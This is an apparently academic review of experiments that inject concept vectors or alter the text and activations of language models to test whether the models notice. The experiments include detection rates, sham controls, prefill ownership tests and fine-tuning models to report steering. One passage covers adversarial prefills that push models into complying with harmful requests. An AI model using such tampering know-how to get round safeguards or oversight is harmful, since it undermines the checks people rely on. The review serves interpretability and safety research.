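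The document also shows why a prompt's results in one model are a poor guide to its results in another. Its first sentence and Lindsey's abstract both tell the model that models can notice injections. Told this, Qwen became slightly more likely to report an injection when there was none, while Llama agreed to almost everything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* likewise calls the test "highly prompt-sensitive" in the two large models it covers.

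### Recovering the concept in bits

Asking which concept the experimenter injected avoids yes and no altogether. The researchers injected one of nine concepts and gave the model a numbered list of these concepts plus "no injection", in five different orders. They then read how much probability the model gave to each digit. To measure how far the answer depends on the injection, they calculated the mutual information between the two. With nine equally likely concepts, this is

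$$I = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{c}\sum_{d} p(d \mid c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(d \mid c)}{p(d)}$$

Here c is the injected concept and d is the predicted one. The probability of predicting d after an injection of c is p(d | c), and p(d) is the average of p(d | c) over all nine injections. If the prediction does not depend on the injection, the two are equal and the result is 0. If every injected concept leads to a different prediction, the result is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates.

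Under the correct-target framing, the figure was 0.62 bits without a document, which leaves an observer about as uncertain as if there were six equally likely concepts. With the pro-introspection document, it was 1.05 bits, which leaves about four. The highest figure, 1.66 bits, came from the poetic framing with the document on human introspection and leaves about three. All 24 prompts yielded at least 0.52 bits.

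The model performs unevenly in the 1.05-bit condition, as the table shows. The first column of figures gives the probability of the right concept when the researchers injected it, and the second gives that concept's average probability over all nine injections.

| Concept | When injected | Over all injections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
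| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

On average the model gives the right concept a probability of 30%, where guessing would give 11%. Nearly three quarters of that comes from "programming" and "truth", but most of the wrong predictions also name one of these two concepts. The model is a version of Qwen for writing code, which may explain why it often predicts "programming". "Love" and "fear" are more informative than their low scores suggest, because the model hardly ever predicts them unless they were injected.

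Mutual information also counts consistent mistakes. If injecting "death" always produced "truth" and injecting "fear" always produced "death", mutual information would be high although every answer was wrong. It therefore measures how much the prediction depends on the injected concept, not just how well the model names it. It doesn't measure how readily the model reports an injection, because the researchers removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

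Without a list, the model could not name the concepts. vgel wrote most of the answer for it, up to "the injected thought seems to be", and checked the probability that the next word would be "cat". Even at the best layer, it was only about 0.5%. The injection mostly raised the probability of words such as "inject", "concept" and "thought", which come from the explanation of the experiment. Cats and bread also have the lowest probabilities in the table, although vgel and colleagues chose the nine concepts partly because the model detected their injections well, so good detection evidently doesn't always come with good recovery of the concept.

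### A signal that fades before the output

All of these recovery figures come from logit lens readings at layer 62 of 64. The information about the concept drops sharply in the last two layers. The yes signal first appears around layer 48, after the injection ends at layer 42. It is strongest around layer 60, where the probability of a yes comes close to 100% in some conditions, and then it also falls before the model answers. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also lose the signal in their final layers, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports late suppression in two still larger models.

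Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that models can carry information about an injection that their answers leave out. vgel and colleagues suggest that the 20% success rate for Claude may therefore be a lower bound. This is possible, but a high probability of yes in a middle layer isn't a detection by itself. The blog post reports two rises in the yes signal. The earlier one, in layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt. The later one, from layer 52 to about 60, appeared under every prompt and also, more weakly, without an injection, so counting it as hidden detection would mean counting hidden false alarms too.

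The final layers may lower the probability of "yes" equally on both kinds of trial, or they may shrink the difference between them. If they lower it equally, they only make the criterion for answering "yes" stricter, and the model could detect more than it reports. A learned habit of denying injections would have this effect. But it can't easily explain why the information about the concept also fades, because that measure leaves out the "no injection" answer and rescales the probabilities of the other digits, so lowering them all by the same proportion would not change the result. The final layers seem to do something more general than making the model say no. The researchers have not identified what it is, and vgel warns that the logit lens can be misleading.

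### Prompts that remove the reason to invent a detection

The background documents encourage the model to report injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested prompts that do the opposite, on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. A yes answer could serve as a pretext for talking about the injected concept, and two of the paper's seven prompt variants remove that pretext. One uses the sentence Lindsey added, and both models still detected injections with it. The other, "anti-reward", is stricter because it promises a reward for detecting an injection but a penalty for mentioning any concept.

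Detection also stayed at moderate rates under this prompt, without false alarms. This is good evidence against the pretext explanation, and stronger than Lindsey's 50 trials could provide. It isn't evidence against the possibility that the vector disrupts the model's default answer of "no", because that would work the same way whatever reason the prompt gives for mentioning a concept.

A "skeptical" variant of the prompt told the models that only 20% of trials contained an injection, when the true share was 50%, and asked them to be conservative. It also produced moderate detection and no false alarms. The original prompt had produced no false alarms either, so the rate could not have fallen even if the models took the warning into account. Requiring a rigid answer format, "Detection: Yes/No", suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen, so a researcher who tested only Gemma could easily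 mistake an effect of the format for an inability to detect injections.

The remaining two variants led to more false alarms and fewer detections. One left out the explanation and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual. The other gave hints, describing injections as "strong associations" and as something "on the tip of your tongue". This wording is similar to the vague framing that gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B some of its best results. Suggestive language therefore has no consistent effect across models, although the two studies also differ in when the injection ends and how they measure a "yes" answer.

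*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes detection as somewhat robust to wording, which is fair for most of these variants. But a much smaller change, to the trial number in the prompt, can also matter. The researchers labeled their trials "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", and all their results of zero false alarms come from this range. Some higher numbers made Gemma report thoughts that nobody had injected. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led it to report detecting "apples".

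## When a model disowns an intervention or claims it as its own

On "Trial 30", Gemma reported an injection that never happened. When an intervention does happen, a model may deny it even though it is shaping the answer, attribute it to the wrong source, or accept an imposed word or state as its own.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B never reported an injection of "irony" in 100 trials, but in one reply it denied detecting a thought and then said it felt "like a character in a philosophical joke." When "mirrors" was injected, one reply also denied detecting a thought, then turned to the limits of self-perception. This is weaker evidence that the injection affected the reply, because a question about a model's own thoughts invites such remarks anyway. Only a comparison with control trials could show whether the injection made them more common.

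Examples of the other two errors come from Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, who changed the text and left the activations alone. While a model was writing its answer, Cetoli replaced every "the" with an unrelated word. Qwen2.5-14B, asked how many letters the English alphabet has, came across "doormat" in its own sentence and suggested that the user had made a typo. Gemma-3-27B found "scarf" in its answer and claimed the word as its own, explaining, "I was trying to be playful." (Models that report a manipulated prompt as an injection also blame the wrong source.)

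Across 19 open models, the share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, but fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been replaced. Even that count is too high, because it includes a reply that listed "hammock" as the first day of the week and proposed replacing it with Sunday, which only corrects a mistake. Cetoli contrasts these replies with the models' predictions, which got worse after the swaps in all 19 models, and concludes that every model registers the intervention internally. But an odd word, no matter who put it there, makes the next word harder for any reader to predict. The models also had no reason to suspect tampering, since nobody had told them it was possible or asked about it.

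### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey's experiment reuses the request from the crossed design, in which Claude reads an everyday sentence and says what word it is thinking about. This time the experimenter writes a random word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation as the answer. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 usually says it was an accident, which is the closer of the two options to the truth.

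The next step is to inject a vector for "bread" while Claude reads the sentence, before the word appears. Opus 4.1 now tends to say it meant the word and to invent a reason for it. In the "bread" example, it then found its own reason bizarre and backed away from it. In another example, the invented reason was plausible enough that the model stated it confidently.

Lindsey compared three conditions, using 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and added a control with a later injection.

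| Condition | Vector | Where it goes in | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | None | – | Shows how often the model disowns an imposed word |
| Matching concept | The imposed word | The sentence | Tests whether an earlier trace of the word makes the model claim it |
| Random concept | A different word | The sentence | Tests whether any disturbance would do the same |
| Late injection | The imposed word | The follow-up question | Tests whether the trace has to come before the word |

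Because "yes, I meant to" is an affirmative answer, injecting a random concept tests whether injection only makes Claude more agreeable. If it did, a vector for "volcanoes" would also make Claude say it meant to write "bread". The late injection tests whether a vector for "bread" makes Claude speak well of bread. If so, injecting the same vector closer to Claude's answer should work at least as well, but it had no similar effect.

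The outcome measure is the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model disowns the word. Claude Sonnet 4 read each reply and judged, yes or no, whether the model claimed to have intended the word. A reply that claims the word and then takes the claim back, as in the "bread" example, doesn't count as an apology. Replies also stopped after 20 tokens, which would cut off many such reversals, so the apology rate measures only the model's first answer. To compare models, Lindsey took each model's largest drop over all layers and strengths, which favours the models, but measured it against whichever baseline had fewer apologies, which works against them. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops.

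Lindsey also checked that Claude could still copy the sentence under the same injection, in case the vector had overwritten the text. This rules out Claude reading the word "bread" in the sentence, but the injection could still make the sentence seem to Claude to be about something that goes with bread.

### What the model compares the word with

A model could judge an imposed word by working out afresh what it would have said, using only the text, or by consulting its activations from when it first read the sentence. The text was the same in every condition, so a model that used only the text would have given the same answer each time. The drop in apologies shows that Opus 4.1 relies at least partly on its earlier activations.

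But the model is also wrong, because the experimenter wrote "bread" and Claude says it meant to write it. By Lindsey's criteria, the report is grounded in an internal state but inaccurate about where the word came from. Human memory works similarly when someone finds a plausible entry in their diary and assumes they wrote it.

When Claude judges whether it meant to say an imposed "bread", it doesn't seem to check simply which word it was about to say. With the same prompt and the same injected tokens, Opus 4.1 was best at naming the injected word when the vector went in about two thirds of the way through the model. With an injection at that layer, it would therefore often have answered "bread" without having the word imposed. Yet injections there did not make it claim an imposed "bread" as its own. The layer that worked best for that was only slightly past the halfway point. This makes it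 difficult to defend Claude by saying that the injection gave it a real intention to say "bread", which it reported correctly.

The model may check whether the word fits the sentence as the model stored it. Lindsey's list of sentences includes "Fresh bread was baking in the oven." After that sentence, a model should accept "bread" as its own answer without any injection, and we could explain this without mentioning intentions. An experimenter could compare cases in which the text makes the word fit with cases in which the vector does.

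Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B without concept vectors. They asked the model to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the start of its answer. One question left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and a matching one named it ("Describe haggis..."). They then replaced what the model had stored while reading one question with what it had stored while reading the other, leaving the answer unchanged.

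The swap worked in both directions. When the model had chosen its own food and the researchers swapped in the haggis question, it wrongly reported that the researchers had started its answer. They could produce this error in all eight topics, though the best moment for the swap varied. They also tested the swap on answers they had started themselves, with words such as "Haggis is". In the five topics where the model reliably noticed this, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

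Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as the model's intent. But these activations also contain everything else the model encoded from the question, including that the user asked about haggis. With that information, the model would be correct to classify "Haggis is" as unremarkable. The experiment shows that the verdict compares the answer with stored activations, and that the swap works even after the answer, just before the verdict.

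They also tested whether the verdict depends on surprise, which Llama represents along identifiable directions in its activations. Keeping only the part of the swap's effect along these directions didn't change the verdict, while the rest of the effect was enough to reverse it. So Llama, at least, probably doesn't use the rise in surprise that Cetoli measured when asked whether it wrote a word.

### Disowning a reply for other reasons

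None of Lindsey's conditions includes a word that Claude chose itself, so the experiment measures how an injection changes the apology rate, not how well Claude distinguishes its own words from someone else's. A model that disowned every word, including its own, would still appear to perform perfectly in the condition without an injection.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, included the missing trials. They put Lindsey's question to ten open models after harmful requests. On some trials the model had written its whole reply, and on others the researchers had written an opening that led it to comply. Their measure is the recognition gap:

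$$\Delta = P(\text{claims reply} \mid \text{own reply}) - P(\text{claims reply} \mid \text{imposed opening})$$

On requests where the opening changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% of the manipulated replies as their own on average. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 points. It claimed about 87% of its own replies and 12.7% of the manipulated ones.

But when the researchers instead asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Qwen3-14B denied tampering almost every time for both kinds of reply, and the gap was zero. From this question alone, they would have concluded that the model couldn't tell the replies apart.

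Even Qwen's large gap, 42 points over all the requests, is poor evidence that it recognises its own writing, because the gap was within one point of zero when the imposed opening was harmless and off topic. Qwen apparently disowned objectionable text, whoever had written it. The two Gemma models tested in the same way disowned harmless openings at least as readily as harmful ones, so they must have used some other cue. Their explanations were no better, though. In 53% of the cases in which Gemma models disowned a manipulated reply, they attributed it to a failure of their safety protocols, which omits the person who wrote the opening.

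Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used harmless preferences to avoid harmful content. For example, if a model consistently preferred indie games to blockbusters, they inserted text in which it argued for blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of such insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text that the researchers had left alone. But it often returned to its own preference while still saying that the inserted text was its own. This happened on 28% of trials with an invented earlier reply and on 25% with inserted reasoning. In these cases the model denied the intervention while resisting it, although resisting may only mean that it still preferred indie games. Changing the writing style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while changing the preference mainly affected whether they returned to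 their own.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and disowned most of the successful programming work it had done. It answered "not me" almost regardless of who had written the transcript. GPT-5.2 and Gemini claimed successful work more readily than failures. But in a separate test that kept the rest of the conversation the same, Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling replaced replies from the originals. Its answers about the programming transcripts are therefore a poor measure of what it can distinguish.

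### Denial as a strict criterion

A model may deny an injection because it has no evidence of one, or because its threshold for reporting one is too high for the evidence it has. In the best test of this, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed Gemma3-27B's refusal direction, which raised both detection and false alarms.

The table shows how far the criterion moved for two possible values of the unaltered model's true false alarm rate.

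| Gemma3-27B | Detection | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, if false alarms are really 0.5% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Unaltered, if they are really 0.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion fell a long way in either case. Suppose that removing the refusal direction had changed only the criterion, and had moved it far enough to produce false alarms on 7.3% of control trials. The detection rate would then be

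$$H = \Phi\bigl(d' + z(0.073)\bigr) = \Phi(d' - 1.45)$$

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 1.34 this gives 45%, and with 1.85 it gives 66%. If the evidence has equal spread on both kinds of trial, a lower criterion would therefore explain about 35 points of the 53-point rise in detection on the first assumption, and all of it on the second.

The researchers summarise many of their results as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, but subtracting false alarms doesn't remove this problem. On the first assumption, the lower criterion would raise that difference from 10 points to 38 without making the model any better at telling the trials apart.

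However, the effect is specific to refusal. The researchers repeated the test on four other models and all of them improved, with peak gains ranging from 15 points for OLMo-3.1-32B to 58 for Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly produced no such gain.

They also tried to train away the habit of denial by giving models that had finished their normal training further direct preference optimization on about 1,000 pairs of answers. In one set of pairs, the favoured answer said that the model has some functional counterpart to feelings and the other denied it. Training on this set increased the difference between hits and false alarms in all five models at an injection strength of 2. Training the models to sound emotional also raised detection, but false alarms rose sharply, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. The results depended on whether the favoured answers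 denied having internal states, which is good evidence that a learned habit of denial suppresses reports.

Removing the same direction made the model better at reporting injections but worse at disowning replies that someone else had started. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from Gemma-3-27B, the recognition gap in the ownership test shrank to 2.4 points, while removing random directions left the gap at an average of 17.6, close to where it started. The two groups removed the direction by different methods, but one explanation covers much of both results. Without the direction, Gemma is readier to say both "yes, I detect a thought" and "yes, I meant that." This helps in the first test, where the model denied injections too often, but hurts in the second, where its denials were often right.

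### The components behind the default "no"

Refusal only partly explains why Gemma says no. The rest comes from the anomaly circuit that the same researchers traced with transcoders, tools that break down a layer's computation into many simpler features. Features they call "gates" produce the default "no", and features they call "evidence carriers" respond to an injection and suppress the gates. For an injection at layer 37, most of the evidence carriers are in the layers immediately after it, and the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

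To check these links, the researchers switched off the evidence carriers during an injection, which roughly doubled activity in the most important gate. They also copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, and Gemma then reported a thought on up to 25.1% of those trials.

Removing the features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference, which counts against the theory that injection pushes the model toward "yes". In Gemma, an injection seems to work by removing a "no" that the model would otherwise give. The gates also become less active when a vector points the opposite way, which may be why reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones in Claude.

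The gates may not be specific to introspection. Many of them respond to ordinary text just before or within a negative answer to a question. If injections also suppress them when the question is whether penguins live at the North Pole, the circuit would be a general one for saying no, and the model would still answer no about penguins only because that answer doesn't depend on the gates alone. Measuring the gates during the unrelated questions would settle this.

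The gates are much less developed in the base model, so later training must build most of this mechanism. They remain after the researchers remove the refusal direction, so the gates and the refusal direction contribute separately to Gemma's denials. The ability to tell injections from control trials doesn't come from learning to refuse either. After OLMo received preference training on several kinds of data, its hit rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 14.4 points. The difference was still 11.5 points without the safety examples, but only 3.8 with safety examples alone, the smallest for any kind of data.

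Another experiment suggests that the trained model has more information than it reports. The researchers added one fixed vector to a single layer of Gemma and trained only this vector, so that the model would answer correctly on injection and control trials. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 points, still without false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, the information about whether there was an injection must come from the rest of the network. The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports.

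### Counting denials

A denial doesn't prove that the model detected nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found denials with a strong yes signal in the middle layers. A false alarm rate of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that almost never says yes can achieve it without being very sensitive.

Counting every denial as a hidden detection would be just as wrong. When Gemma denies an injected thought and then jokes about irony, the vector may well have affected its writing, but ordinary steering does that too. Such replies need their own category, and scorers should apply it to both injection and control trials without knowing which are which. For ownership questions, the experimenter also needs to know how often the model disowns words it did write. Without that figure, Opus 4.6's disclaimers would look like excellent self-knowledge.

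## Matching sham interventions and checking that the test can detect success

A control trial leaves the model's activations alone, so it differs from an injection trial in several ways at once. An injection adds a concept, changes the length of the state, moves it somewhere ordinary text may never take it, and alters what the model is about to write. If the model says yes more often under injection, any of these could be the reason. Surgeons face a similar problem when they test an operation, and some compare it with a sham operation that includes the incision but leaves out the repair. A sham intervention likewise disturbs the model as much as the injection does in one chosen respect, but lacks the feature that the model is supposed to detect. (Ferrara also uses "sham" for runs in which nobody alters anything, which are control trials.)

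### What to match

| Sham | What it shares with the injection | What differs | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | Length of the added vector | Direction, which is random | The model reports any large enough change |
| Meaning-matched | The concept | How the concept gets there | The model reports the concept, whatever put it there |
| Damage-matched | How far the model's output shifts | Direction, and usually length | The model reports that something has disrupted its processing |

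Many studies don't require any of these. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for example, credits a model with introspective awareness at a given setting if its detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate on control trials.

Norm matching is the most common of the three, and several positive results remain when it is used. Claude noticed few random vectors, and the models that Zou and colleagues tested located them at below-chance rates. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random noise of the same length at every layer, under 16 prompts. The noise hardly changed the probability of a yes under 15 of them. Under the vague framing with the poetic document, it raised the probability by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 45.1 for concept vectors. So vector length can't explain most of the effect.

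Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently. Ferrara notes that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses, so it tends to disturb the model less than a concept vector of the same length. A norm-matched random sham is therefore too mild, which makes the concept vector look more distinctive than it is. *Did I See It or Think It?* gives the same caution about its own random control.

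Random vectors can be detectable too. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), the open model OLMo 3 32B had to say which of nine sentences the researchers had injected a vector into, with no option to answer "none". The base model was right on 89.6% of trials. Half of the trials used random directions, so even if it located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. The injections were strong, at four times the typical length of a state, and covered whole sentences. Still, the result suggests that a model that doesn't report a random vector may have information about it but no reason to call it a thought.

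A meaning-matched sham introduces the same concept in a different way. The main example is the set of prompt-manipulation trials by Singh and colleagues. An experimenter can also use different methods to build several vectors for one concept and then give them equal lengths. This matters for models trained to detect injections, which are discussed below.

### How to measure damage

Ferrara built damage matching into *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (OWMI), published in August 2026. The study measures how much an intervention changes the model's probabilities for the next token. If p is the distribution without the intervention, q the distribution with it, and m their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

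$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 if they have no token in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible and an intervention moves their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 25% and 75%. The average of the two distributions is 57.5% and 42.5%, and the divergence is about 0.24.

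To match the damage, the experimenter computes the divergence at each position in a fixed text and takes the mean, then scales a random vector until its mean divergence equals that of the real intervention. A random vector usually does less damage than a concept vector of the same length, so it normally has to be longer. One random vector therefore can't match both length and damage, and a careful experiment would use two, one matched for each. If a model reports the concept vector more often than either random vector, neither length nor damage alone is enough to explain the difference.

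Two vectors that cause equal divergence in the output can affect it in different ways. A vector for bread may make the model write about bread, while a random vector of equal impact may make it produce gibberish. A large internal disturbance can also have only a small effect on the output, because later components sometimes compensate for a change in an earlier one.

### What OWMI did

The study covers eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each trial starts from an ordinary benchmark question, such as a school arithmetic problem. Ferrara alters the model's computation and asks the model whether the computation changed, how confident it is, and where the change was. Ferrara also uses the same question in a control trial, a trial with a random direction, and a trial for a text-only observer, which is an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text. If the model's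 reports are no better than the observer's, they add nothing to what an outside reader could infer.

Unlike the interventions in the rest of this literature, these rescale or remove activity, for example by setting a state to zero or turning down an attention head. None of the scored interventions adds a chosen concept, so there was no concept for the models to name. The study tests whether models notice changes to their processing in general, and its results don't directly contradict findings about injected concepts.

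Damage matching succeeded for only one model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the random direction produced a divergence of 0.231, compared with 0.234 for the intervention. In Mistral-7B, the random direction's divergence was about 40% higher than the intervention's (0.080 compared with 0.057). The other six models received random directions matched only on length, although some of the paper's captions call the control impact-matched throughout.

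The main measure is the difference between intervention and control trials, as d′ and as AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen intervention trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen control trial, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For plain yes-or-no answers it equals

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F)$$

Ferrara also defines a stricter quantity, m₀, the gap between the yes rates on intervention and control trials as damage to the model's output shrinks toward zero. If a model still reports interventions that leave its output unchanged, it can't be inferring them from degraded output. If the average gap were 20 points but only 5 points remained at zero damage, m₀ would be 5, and Ferrara would attribute 1 − 5/20, or 75%, of the average gap to "leakage", the intervention directly influencing the words of the report. The study gives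 no value for m₀ or the leakage share. The average gap was 0.14 points, too small to divide by, and Ferrara never checked on these trials whether the altered component mattered for the task.

### What OWMI found

Over 11,216 pairs of trials from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, AUROC was 0.5007. Ferrara used an equivalence test to find the largest advantage consistent with the data, which was below 0.15 percentage points. That corresponds to a gap of 0.3 points between H and F.

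Such a bound alone would be weak evidence about a model that almost never answers yes. For example, a model with a d′ of 1 and one false alarm in 20,000 trials would have a hit rate of 0.19% and an AUROC of 0.5009. The separate d′ values, 0.017 for Qwen and 0.022 for Mistral, are better evidence that these two models' answers carried almost no information about the intervention.

Two models appeared to succeed in smaller samples, but neither result held up. Gemma-2-9B had a d′ of 0.53 over 88 pairs, but its AUROC was only 0.511, where 0.5 is chance. Mistral's d′ was 0.37 over 74 pairs but fell to the 0.022 reported above when measured over 3,646 pairs.

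Damage also affected which trials counted. In a second set of measurements on three models, 14.4% of replies were unreadable under intervention and 11.1% without it, so dropping those trials leaves a selected sample. When Ferrara counted unreadable replies in the main analysis as no evidence of detection, the pooled d′ fell from 0.004 to −0.12. Neither value indicates detection, but this choice could easily decide the result of a test for a small positive effect.

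The random directions produced the most surprising numbers. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 4.5% of control trials, 6.7% of intervention trials and 38% of random-direction trials. Comparing the last with the first gives

$$d' = z(0.380) - z(0.045) = -0.31 + 1.69 \approx 1.4$$

So GLM detected one kind of disturbance rather well but missed the kind the study was about. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B also reported the random direction more often than the intervention. These figures fit Ferrara's conclusion that reports respond to disturbance and not to the particular object altered. They fit less well with the paper's broader conclusion that current open models can't detect when somebody has altered their computation. The figures come from unpaired trials at one layer, and nobody calibrated how much damage the random direction did to these three models.

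In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered no on every readable intervention and control trial, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 with the intervention and 0.86 without it. The yes/no answers alone would have missed this difference. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5 under the usual assumptions. But a model might become less confident after any disruption, and Ferrara doesn't report the same comparison for the damage-matched random direction.

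So far, no successful result has held up against a sham intervention matched for damage. The detections of injected concepts that held up against shams matched for norm have not been tested this way. In the one model with a proper damage match, the yes-or-no answers had already failed against ordinary control trials, so there was no success for the stricter comparison to check.

### Why a null result needs a known positive

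A negative result can mean that the model detected nothing or that the test failed to register a detection. The question may be badly worded, the intervention may have no effect on the model, or the scoring may discard correct answers. The usual remedy is a positive control, in which the experimenter runs the test on a case where the ability is known to be present and checks that the test detects it.

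Ferrara used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on 400 intervention trials and 400 control trials. In the intervention trials, a random direction replaced the model's state at the first three tokens in layer 16. When tested on 100 new directions, the trained model answered yes on all 100 intervention trials and no on all 100 control trials.

The resulting d′ of 5.15 is the highest this test could have produced, because Ferrara replaces rates of 0 and 1 with 0.005 and 0.995 when there are 100 trials, and d′ is then z(0.995) − z(0.005). A thousand perfect trials of each kind would have given 6.58. The data are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% on each kind of trial, and at 3% d′ would be near 3.8.

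This rules out a broken scoring pipeline, but it doesn't show that the test would catch a weaker ability. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, has a d′ of perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 for injected concepts and answers no most of the time. OWMI also requires models to return only a JSON object, a rigid data format that may affect what they report. A model trained on the test's own questions wouldn't have this difficulty. Running OWMI's prompts on a published case of moderate success would be a more demanding check.

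Ferrara compared the positive control only with control trials, and drew the questions for the two kinds of trial separately from one pool instead of pairing them. A random-direction sham would not have worked here, because the model had learned to report when a state was replaced with a random direction.

Ferrara's second check was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. It distinguished intervention trials from control trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and made no errors at later layers, so the intervention did leave a readable trace. But a disturbance can spread through any network of this type, so a readable trace doesn't mean that the network has learned to use it. In a network with random weights, a probe trained by Rubin and colleagues picked the altered sentence out of nine with 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% when the labels were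 shuffled. After a small part of OLMo's training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance.

They also found that the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the injection moved from layer 0 to layer 6. OWMI tested six layers between 8 and 31 on three models, but its comparison of all eight models used only layer 16.

### Training a model to report steering

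Ferrara's positive control used the method from Fonseca Rivera and Africa's *Steering Awareness* (2025). They fine-tuned seven open models on vectors for 500 concepts, injected about two thirds of the way through the network at the last token of the prompt. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept vector and asked the model to name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. An eighth used random noise of matched length, and the last eighth had no injection. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' other abilities.

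They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. None raised a false alarm on the clean trials in this comparison.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Concept named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
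| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The absence of false alarms in the table is somewhat less certain than it appears, because Gemma-2-9B had false alarm rates of 4% to 6% in a separate test of where to inject, including 5% at the usual position.

An earlier, related experiment trained only DeepSeek-7B, on 40 concepts. Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections and raised false alarms on 6.7% of control trials. After training, at the best injection strength, it detected 19 of 20 new concepts, named 17 of them, and raised no false alarms in 60 control trials. Stronger injections left detection at 95% but reduced correct naming to 55%. The same model reached only 50% in the later study, which used many more concepts and a different range of strengths, so the first result depended heavily on the experimental setup.

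Training lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on a test of school arithmetic from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the added weights by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection.

### Introspection or a learned signature

A model trained to detect injections might just have learned to recognize a signature they leave, such as a hidden state vector with an unusually large norm. Singh and colleagues test only models without such training, because fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity.

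In *Steering Awareness*, the trained Gemma-2-9B denied an injection on 94% of trials with random vectors as long as the concept vectors, so it was not detecting injections by vector length. But it had been trained to treat "no injection" as the correct answer to noise, even though the researchers had in fact altered the activations. Ferrara's model learned to say yes to random directions, and did so perfectly. The two models were thus trained to give opposite answers to much the same kind of event, so what "I detect an injection" tracks in such a model depends on which examples the trainers labelled as injections.

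Direction appears to be what matters. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by other methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured each one's cosine similarity to the training vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

| How the researchers built the vector | Cosine with the training vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
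| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

They conclude that the model learned a geometric detector rather than a general anomaly detector. This comparison is the closest they come to a meaning-matched sham, and detection does not follow the intended meaning. However, a principal component may represent the concept poorly, and they don't show that each vector steers the model toward the concept equally well.

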